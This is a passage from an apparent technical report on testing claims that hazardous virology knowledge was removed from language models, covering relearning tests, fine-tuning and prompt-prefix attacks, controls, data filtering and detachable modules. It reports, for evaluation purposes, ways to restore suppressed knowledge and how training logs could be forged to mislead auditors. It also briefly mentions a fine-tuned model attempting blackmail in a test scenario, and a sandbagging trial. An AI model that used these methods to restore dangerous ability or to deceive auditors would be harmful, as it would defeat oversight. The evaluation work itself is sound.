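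A reviewer should expect a record of every setting the testers tried, including the ones they discarded. It should cover how long the model could reason, how many attempts it had at each question, and whether its safeguards were switched off. The last setting is crucial for a removal claim because a test with the safeguards on may measure only the safeguards. The reviewer also needs to know how many hours and how much computing the testers used, and how the best score rose as they used more. If the best score after 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours was 27%, 30%, 34% and 39%, then 39% is clearly not the limit, and the developer stopped too early. If the scores were 27%, 31%, 32% and 32%, the returns would have levelled off.

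When results level off, that is evidence only about the kind of method the testers used. In the auditing trial, more prompting would probably not have exposed the concealing model that resisted it, but a single demonstration did. The record should therefore show separate curves for prompting, tools and training, and the developer should take each method as far as the people named in the removal claim could. If users can only send the model text, it may be enough that results from prompting and tools have levelled off. But a developer who publishes the weights without trying fine-tuning has left out the method that worked best in the trial.

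## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden knowledge

In the sandbagging trial, fine-tuning exposed ability that prompting had missed, but fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. If a supposedly unlearned model answers virology questions after training on virology papers, the answers may have remained in its weights, or it may have learned them from the papers. A relearning test is evidence about removal only if it can distinguish between these explanations.

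### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that doesn't train the model on the facts used to test it. They randomly split the facts that a developer tried to remove into two groups, T and V, then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing all of T would not help anyone guess a fact in V. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help someone guess the year Pac-Man came out. If the model knows V after training on T, it can't have learned V from that training, so its weights must already have held the knowledge.

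Training on the questions in T can restore correct answers to those in V because the developer suppressed both groups together. If the unlearning mostly gave the model a general tendency to get such questions wrong, training on T weakens that tendency for every question it affects, including those in V.

Deeb and Roger define removal with a thought experiment. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. An unlearning procedure has removed the founding date if the finished weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ as the true answer, $\theta$ as the original weights and $U$ as the unlearning procedure, this means

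$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

This definition is a better target than zero mutual information between activations and answers, because a decoder with no information about which history is real cannot supply the knowledge itself. But it only suits facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as arbitrary dates, so it does not suit much of virology.

In the experiments, Deeb and Roger divided each set of questions into five groups of 157. They fine-tuned on four groups (628 questions), tested on the fifth, and repeated this with a different choice of test group. The main model was Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary prose, but the fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions. They measured success by the recovery rate:

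$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates of historical events so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning recovered most of the dates.

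The 88% recovery rate is not adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 70% after fine-tuning, an unlearned model that only guessed would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 37 points above guessing, compared with 45 for the original model. The adjusted rate of 81% also supports the conclusion that most of the knowledge remained.

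The design is still in use. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adopts it with the same four-to-one split.

### What counts as independent

The inference fails if training on T would improve the score on V even for a model that had never learned either. Ordinary benchmarks often have this problem. WMDP contains pairs of questions that ask for the same fact in slightly different words, and groups that test one skill with different numbers. Deeb and Roger filtered out such questions aggressively, keeping only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity, and most of those they discarded were probably usable.

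The researchers also made a dataset of facts that were independent by construction, by inventing names and assigning each a random birth year. The inference depends on a model being unable to work out some of the facts from the others. To check this, they took a model that had never seen the birth years, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. At least part of the difference comes from picking the best score from several runs. They ran this check only on the birth years because every version of Llama 3 has already learned the other facts.

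For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but this time the other two methods had rates below 35%, so they had apparently removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger had taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning, and they suspect that knowledge acquired this way is more superficial and easier to erase. A developer who plants invented facts in a model and then removes them has therefore shown little about whether the method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

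An early version of the birthday dataset accidentally gave a few names two different birthdays, and fine-tuning on it recovered the information after unlearning. When a peer reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them. Fine-tuning then failed to recover most of the information for two of the three methods.

Researchers also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew to be hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by training only the second half, so the knowledge in the first half could not have changed. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

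A negative result is still weak evidence of removal, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, restoring T would not restore V. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on two of five topics answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. Either removal or very fine-grained suppression could produce this negative result.

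The design also does not cover skills, because abilities such as writing code or troubleshooting a failing experiment do not divide into independent facts. The test is therefore best suited to claims about factual knowledge, which is only part of what makes a model dangerous.

### Recovery after very little training

Another approach is to fine-tune on too little material to plausibly teach the missing knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this with Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, comparing two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training, which nobody claims removes knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

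| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The last column is the better evidence because the retain set contains general biology but not the hazardous material. Later papers sometimes mistakenly attribute the 62.4% to the retain set. All three models fully recovered with 1,000 retain-set examples. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

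The RMU result is hard to explain as new learning. Ten passages of general biology can't contain the answers to several hundred specialised questions, and because they were ordinary text, they can't have taught the model to exploit the multiple-choice format either. The model's score of 61.6% is also well above the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on these questions by always choosing the longest option. The case against negative preference optimisation is weaker, because Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned that model on multiple-choice questions and its score of 47.4% is barely better than the longest-option rule.

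They also recovered knowledge without training. At each layer of the RMU model, they found the average difference between its activations and the original model's on hazardous questions, and removed that direction while the model ran. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, matching the original model's.

### Fine-tuning as a bound on prompting

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that providers should run fine-tuning tests even if they keep their weights private and their users can only send prompts. Nobody can try every prompt, so the best prompt found so far gives only a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. Fine-tuning is a harsher test than prompting because it changes the weights, and it serves the same purpose as testing a structure under a heavier load than it should ever carry.

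Che and colleagues made 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by applying eight methods and saving the model at eight stages of each. They added one version that other researchers had published, then attacked all 65 in eleven ways. Five attacks searched for effective prompts, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

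Fine-tuning on biology papers was generally the strongest attack. For the best version of RMU, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 26% with no attack, 34% after the best prompt attack and 57% after the best tampering attack. For representation rerouting, which had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, the figures were 26%, 28% and 66%. Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

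The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually recovers at least as much as prompting, but this is not guaranteed. A particular fine-tuning run can do worse than the best prompt, even though someone with access to the weights could leave them unchanged and use that prompt. All 65 models also came from the same original model, so the pattern may differ for models derived from another.

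Fine-tuning may teach the model something new. This is harmless when the goal is to estimate the risk of an open release, because it only makes the estimate more cautious, but it matters for a claim that knowledge was removed. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on papers from the same field as the questions and had no comparison model that had never been taught the material. Their results show that these models would be easy to restore after an open release, but show less clearly how much knowledge the weights still held.

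### When fine-tuning teaches the test

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to relearning tests in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. The model's accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though it could not have had hidden knowledge of these authors.

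Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations, patterns that help predict the answers without being part of the facts in question. For example, the model might learn that correct options tend to be more specific than incorrect ones. Each author has ten questions, so a split that put the same author's questions in both the training and held-out sets would also leak real information. In either case, a reviewer who ran this test on an unlearned model would see held-out answers improve and could wrongly conclude that the model had retained the knowledge.

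Results also depended on the format of the questions. Feng and colleagues scored models either by the letter (A to D) or by the full answer text to which they gave the highest probability. After fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, particularly if they had been unlearned with negative preference optimisation. Relearning also tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A reviewer who picks the wrong format could therefore miss hidden knowledge.

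The sentence structure of fine-tuning data can matter even more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some of TOFU's invented authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions with the same wording about different authors. The questions with the same wording consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one setting, they restored names after a few updates, while the other facts restored none. This is good evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model had to write out an invented name in full rather than choose from a list.

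The same researchers found a flaw in earlier comparisons, which gave larger datasets more training steps and measured recovery only at the end. They instead gave every dataset the same number of steps and, because recovery can peak partway through, reported the highest score. The highest score is partly luck, so any model used for comparison should also be judged by its highest score.

### How much a prompt can carry

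Feng and colleagues extend their objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used an automated search to find a prefix of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% when placed before each question. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a prefix of this length can carry

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}.$$

Naming one of four options takes two bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the correct answers as

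$$1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430\ \text{bits}.$$

The prefix was therefore long enough to contain all the answers that it seemed to recover. The true requirement is even lower, because guessing supplies some correct answers for free. The least information that allows someone to get 55% of four-option questions right is

$$\log_2 4-H(0.55)-0.45\log_2 3\approx 0.29\ \text{bits per question},$$

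where $H$ is the entropy of an event with that probability. For 1,300 questions, this comes to about 380 bits.

But these figures show only what the prefix *could* contain. Łucki and colleagues tuned it on six questions, and tried to reproduce the original model's activations only on those six. It is hard to see how this could have put the answers to more than 1,200 other questions into the prefix. A simpler explanation is that the prefix switches off the suppression.

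To support their explanation, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised the answers, then tuned a prefix on that copy using seven questions. The same prefix raised the unmodified model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers from one model to the other, or it may only have helped the unmodified model, which already knew some biology, with multiple-choice questions. Repeating the experiment with a copy that had memorised *wrong* answers would be more informative, since a prefix that carried answers should then lower the score.

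Their result about format is harder to dismiss. With the prefix from the automated search, the RMU model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Łucki and colleagues had similarly found that, with some prefixes, the model could hold a conversation again but often gave confident wrong answers. The prefix made the model much better at recognising correct answers, but that does not mean an attacker could get useful explanations from the model.

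### Two principles for better tests

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. Minimal information injection means a test should not add information to the model. Downstream task awareness means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including to generate free text. They recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may supply, and report results for every format.

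A removal claim depends on whether the information added by fine-tuning bears on the answers being tested, which a count of bits doesn't measure. Deeb and Roger's design seems to break the first principle, since the correct answers to 628 four-option questions amount to 1,256 bits. But if the facts are independent, none of that information concerns the held-out questions.

However, independent facts do not rule out spurious correlations. Phi-1.5 improved after fine-tuning on at most 500 multiple-choice questions, fewer than Deeb and Roger used. They showed that spurious correlations were not a serious problem for the birthdays dataset, but did not show this for the other datasets. Such correlations could explain part of the 88%, but seem unlikely to explain all of it, because they would have to bring a model without the knowledge close to the original model's score.

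The design only partly satisfies the second principle. Deeb and Roger used different formats for unlearning and testing, so they would have caught a method that suppressed knowledge in only one format. But every test was multiple-choice, so the 88% measures how well models recognised the right answer, not whether they could explain it. Pal (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning and overlooks what models write.

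### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

A 2026 replication fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that could not have taught them any biology. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. MMLU, a broad academic test, measured changes in general ability.

| Unlearning method | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
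|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

Biology scores rose in all six cases, but the replication excluded gradient ascent from its count because that model's MMLU score also more than doubled, which suggests that the training had repaired a broken model. Even so, any biology the repaired model knew was already in the weights, because training on arithmetic can't have taught it. The repair would also have restored general test-taking skill, so the biology score overstates the hidden knowledge. Test-taking skill may also partly explain the scores of every model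 that ended near or below 46%, the score available from always choosing the longest option. Only RMU and its variant finished well above that level without a rise in MMLU.

The replication also checked whether recovered answers reflected real understanding, by examining the model's written explanation wherever it had switched from a wrong answer to the right one. The explanation supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for its variant. These figures come from a related experiment that removed a direction from the activations, as Łucki and colleagues had done. A smaller and less careful check after the arithmetic training found a similar pattern.

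Even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, explanations supported the answer in only 63% and 60% of cases, which makes the 40% and 47% look less damning. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning itself rather than from false recovery. Still, a reviewer who counts every regained point as regained knowledge will overstate how much knowledge was hidden.

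### Comparing with a never-taught model

The best way to allow for new learning, test-taking tricks and changes of format is to put a never-taught model through the same fine-tuning. Suppose a reviewer tests an unlearned model, a comparable model that never saw the virology material, and the original model. All three answer the same 1,000 held-out questions before and after the same fine-tuning. These figures are invented:

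| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 30% | 62% | 32 |
| Never taught (control) | 28% | 44% | 16 |
| Original | 64% | 66% | 2 |

The control had nothing to recover, so its gain of 16 points measures what the fine-tuning teaches. The unlearned model gained 32 points, so about half of its improvement needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that its weights still held some of the knowledge. To express this as a share of what the original model knew, compare the scores after fine-tuning:

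$$\frac{\text{unlearned}-\text{control}}{\text{original}-\text{control}}=\frac{62-44}{66-44}\approx 82\%$$

Now suppose the unlearned model had reached only 45%. Its gain would be 15 points, about the same as the control's, and the hidden share would be about 5%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would still be 45/66, or 68%, which sounds like a serious failure, so a reviewer without the control could easily reject a true claim.

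The scores after fine-tuning are more informative than the gains, because unlearning can push a model's starting score below chance. A model that started at 10% would gain 34 points just by reaching the control's 44%. The 18-point difference between 62% and 44% has a margin of error of about four points with 1,000 questions, but about 11 points with 157, the size of Deeb and Roger's test groups.

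A control can change the conclusion drawn from a fine-tuning test. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, then refitted the last layer using all ten digits. The original classifiers then recognised the digit 3 with 97.5% accuracy, and classifiers that had never seen a 3 before the refit reached 95.3%. A score of 95% from a classifier that had undergone unlearning would therefore not show that it had retained knowledge of the 3, although without the control it would look like a clear failure of unlearning.

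In other cases, the control strengthens the evidence of hidden knowledge. *From Dormant to Deleted* also studied image classifiers, but fine-tuned them only on examples they were supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a classifier retrained without those examples stayed at 50%. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a control that had never been taught the removed content, and the results varied sharply between datasets. On a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control.

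A control also makes it possible to test skills, which Deeb and Roger's design cannot do. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. Fine-tuning on Korean itself teaches Korean, but all the models received the same training, so the difference in speed must have come from what their weights already held.

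The comparison is fair only if the models are equally good at learning. Unlearning sometimes damages a model so badly that it learns everything slowly, which could hide leftover knowledge. A reviewer can check for this by also teaching both models newly invented facts. If the unlearned model learns those more slowly too, its slow progress in virology is not evidence of removal.

### When no control exists

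Tests on large language models usually lack a control, which would be a model retrained without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes such retraining as computationally infeasible. Without that control, the conclusions a reviewer can draw depend on how much knowledge returns during fine-tuning.

If most of the held-out facts return after fine-tuning on independent facts or an unrelated subject, the reviewer should reject the removal claim. The RMU results fit this pattern. An RMU model whose score rises from 28% to nearly 70% after fine-tuning on arithmetic must have had most of the knowledge already, and requiring a control before drawing that conclusion would be unreasonable.

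A moderate gain is inconclusive by itself, but substitutes for a control can help explain it. The reviewer could fine-tune an older model released before the facts were published, as Feng and colleagues did with Phi-1.5. The reviewer could also show the fine-tuned model only the four answer choices, without the question. If it still scores 45%, a score of 47% on the full questions is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. Free-text questions about names or dates are better because the answers are hard to guess. If the gain remains ambiguous after these checks, the reviewer should treat the claim as unproven.

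If fine-tuning restores almost none of the knowledge, the result counts in the developer's favour only if the same fine-tuning restores it in a copy of the model where it was deliberately suppressed. Probes need the same check. The reviewer should also try several formats and learning rates, and both related and unrelated training data, since Pal found that models differ in which kind of data they resist.

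The model must also still work after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning test on 11 versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The RMU version regained 27 points of accuracy. Some of the others regained little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour. The one method that largely withstood fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem. Its best version reached only 36% after the strongest attack, but scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

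## Evidence from the training record

Probes, exams and fine-tuning all test a finished model. A developer can instead point to how it built the model and argue that the model has no knowledge of virology because its training data contained none. If true, this would settle the cases that fine-tuning leaves ambiguous, because the model would have no hidden knowledge to recover. But the argument holds only if filtering removed the hazardous material from the data, nothing else in training led to the ability, and the training run the developer describes produced the released weights.

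### How much a filter misses

A filter's recall is the share of the hazardous material that it catches. Suppose 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, or one billion tokens, is hazardous. A filter with 99% recall still lets 10 million of those tokens through, about as much text as a thousand research papers. They would make up only one in 100,000 of the corpus's tokens, and it is uncertain how much a model would learn from them. Still, filtering with 99% recall does not show that the model never saw hazardous material.

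Spot checks of the filtered corpus are unlikely to find the hazardous material that the filter missed. If the average document has 1,000 tokens and the missed material sits in whole documents, about 10,000 of the billion documents are hazardous. A reviewer who reads 1,000 documents at random has a 1% chance of seeing one. Even if the reviewer read 300,000 and found none, the 3/n rule would still allow for 10 million hazardous tokens in the corpus.

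Recall is much easier to measure directly, by running the filter on documents experts have already labelled hazardous. If it catches all of 300 such documents, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. This bound applies only to similar documents, so a test on English journal articles would show little about how well the filter catches forum posts or papers in Chinese.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

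Hazardous text also appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filters that remove individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

To label the training text, the researchers picked out 600 entries related to medicine from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder for an existing language model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these entries, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little compute, and ran it on the whole corpus. One version of the filter left medical tokens in the model's input, but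 the model was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never received the original.

Medical tokens appeared in 77% of documents. A comparable filter for whole documents flagged 18% of them, and about half of the tokens it discarded were not medical. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology capability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical capability.

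At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text so badly that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching the model trained with document filtering took about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, and one gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism. Their scores in other subjects fell little or not at all.

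These are impressive results from a classifier that made many mistakes. It disagreed with the automatic labels on 11% of tokens, and its F1 score was 0.894. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are medical:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 score of 0.894 is consistent with a recall as low as 81%, which would occur if precision were perfect, so the filter could have missed almost a fifth of the medical tokens. The labels are also noisy, so true recall could be higher or lower.

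When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with an inaccurate classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it discards anything even slightly suspicious. This removed medical knowledge more thoroughly but also weakened the models in other subjects, and recovering that lost performance takes a larger model and more computing.

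Filtering also became more effective as models grew, but this may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous abilities from the few examples that filters miss. Similarly, GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

A filtered model may still recognise text about a subject it has not learned. Linear probes could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, probably because unfamiliar words are easy to spot. The probes did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in small token-filtered models. Finding that a model represents "this is virology" therefore does not show that the filter failed.

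### What else could have taught the ability

A perfect filter on the pretraining data would not cover later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with answers, which often come from another model (the teacher). If the teacher was trained on virology, its answers to questions about vaccines may contain some of the material that the developer filtered out. A developer may also start from an older model instead of random weights, and that model may have been trained on unfiltered text. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

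Filtering the fine-tuning data may not be enough either. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant behaviour in Gemini models seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, which made removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data a natural remedy. The company's June 2026 follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that such filtering often works surprisingly badly.

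The researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo 3, another language model. When they trained it on a newer Gemini model's answers to those prompts, it doubted that the year was really 2026 and attempted blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when they used the original Olmo answers instead, so the newer Gemini model's answers were mostly responsible.

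Google DeepMind then looked for the training examples responsible for each behaviour. For the confusion about dates, it selected the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either teacher role-played. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that similar behaviour in the remaining examples makes up for the deleted ones, though it does not know which examples are responsible.

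This is a serious problem for claims about how a model behaves, but less so for claims about what it knows. Thousands of answers can all nudge a model towards playing roles, so deleting 5% of them leaves plenty. But a model can't piece together an arbitrary fact, such as a person's date of birth, from thousands of answers that don't mention it. Virology involves both facts and skills. A model is unlikely to guess an unpublished measurement, but it might learn from chemistry or plant biology how to troubleshoot an experiment. The training record is therefore better evidence that a model lacks particular facts than that it lacks a skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their filter, which looks for text *about* medicine and could miss text that improves medical ability in some other way.

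### Modules that a developer can detach

If some hazardous text will always get past the filter, a developer can try to control where the model stores what it learns from it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the approach of Shilov and colleagues, who reserved part of a network for one dangerous subject. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each of several subjects to every layer's feed-forward block. The output of the enlarged block is

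$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the ordinary block, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts run and which parts learn. These are the settings for the main experiments, with the rule for unlabelled text from a separate one:

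| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Shared network, plus one random module 20% of the time | Every part that runs |
| Labelled virology | Shared network and virology module | The module always, the shared network half the time |
| Unlabelled | Shared network and all modules | Every part |

After training, the developer switches off or deletes the virology module. Roland and colleagues measure what is left with a compute ratio. They record how an ordinary model's loss on virology text falls during training, then find the step at which that model was as good as the one they are testing:

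$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{\text{step at which the ordinary model reached the tested model's loss}}{\text{step at which it reached its own final loss}}$$

A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. This ratio is not comparable with Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000, which comes from comparing separate models of different sizes.

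A model that never saw a subject can still have a high compute ratio, because general language ability helps it predict any text. On a set of simple children's stories, the researchers removed topics such as alien encounters and then briefly fine-tuned the models on them:

| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, modules off | 0.77 | 0.86 |
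| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Compared with the filtered models, 0.77 looks about as good as never having trained on the topic, though it would look like a failure without that comparison.

Roland and colleagues then tested removing virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at every size, and both methods removed the subjects more thoroughly in larger models. The researchers did only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to a change in how they combined updates.

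Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the test became easier to resist as models grew. The researchers always fine-tuned on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which was about 20% of the subject's original training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. They say this budget represents a limited adversary, and they expect more data to restore some of the ability, even in filtered models.

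GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no labels. The filter treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text, which amounts to a recall of about 50%. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than the filter's (0.96 against 0.99). GRAM probably did better on the removed subjects because much of what the network learns from unlabelled virology ends up in the module, as in Shilov and colleagues' method. Roland and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly.

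A reviewer can inspect the released file to confirm that a detachable module is missing. With the developer's full version, the reviewer can also run a virology test, first with the module on to confirm that the test detects the ability, and then with it off. For a model on the developer's own servers, the reviewer also needs some assurance that the module stays off for ordinary customers.

But a missing module does not show that the shared network learned no virology. In the main experiments, the shared network learned from about half of the labelled batches. In the experiments on children's stories, when it learned from all the labelled batches, the compute ratio on removed topics rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning. When it learned from none, the figures were 0.69 and 0.78. The reviewer therefore needs the training record to check this setting, because it is not visible in the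 file. Roland and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, and they do not know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

### Certified data removal

Some simple models allow a mathematical proof that training data has been removed from them. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call removal certified if it provably meets the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ standard from privacy research, which compares the edited model with one retrained without the deleted example. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at zero, no outcome is more than about 11% more likely after removal than after retraining.

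The proof covers linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. These have a single best set of weights, and the curvature of the loss shows roughly how far the best weights would move if one example disappeared. The method makes that move in one step:

$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $w^*$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The step leaves a small error that could reveal something about the deleted example, so the developer must add enough random noise during the original training to hide the error. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

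Deep networks have no single best set of weights, so the proof does not apply to them. Researchers have found partial substitutes. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a version that adds a damping term to stabilize the curvature, and *SoK* describes methods that fine-tune with noise. The strongest guarantees are still for simple models. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), which adjusts the noise to each deleted example, fully certifies noisy training only for ridge regression, a linear method. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the working example that meets every assumption is also a linear model.

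Even a certificate for a large language model would certify the removal of data rather than abilities. Guo and colleagues point out that if training is differentially private, so that no single example has much effect on the result, then doing nothing already counts as certified removal. A developer who trained a model this way could truthfully certify the removal of each virology paper in turn without changing the model. A certificate would be useful only if it covered the combined removal of all the data that taught the model the ability.

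### The same weights from different data

The remaining assumption is that the released weights came from the run that the developer describes. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that the weights cannot prove this. A typical training step computes a gradient for each example in a small batch and moves the weights according to the average:

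$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$$

Here $b$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ is the step size. Different batches can have the same average gradient. In a model with a single weight, a batch of two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 moves the weight as far as a batch with gradients of 0 and 4.

A dishonest developer can keep the original model and falsify its training log. For every batch that contained the deleted data, the developer finds other examples with nearly the same average gradient and lists those in the log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they demonstrated it on standard models and datasets. Training with or without the data can therefore produce the same weights, so inspecting the weights cannot show whether the data was used.

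Forging a training log is a bigger threat to a claim that a model never trained on certain data than to a claim that it lacks an ability. Forging does not change the weights, so a capability test can still expose any knowledge it would have exposed before. It may also be harder to find substitute data for a whole field than for one person's records, although Thudi and colleagues' results do not settle that. Forging is most likely to mislead reviewers who skip capability tests because the log looks clean.

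### Logs, re-runs and cryptographic proofs

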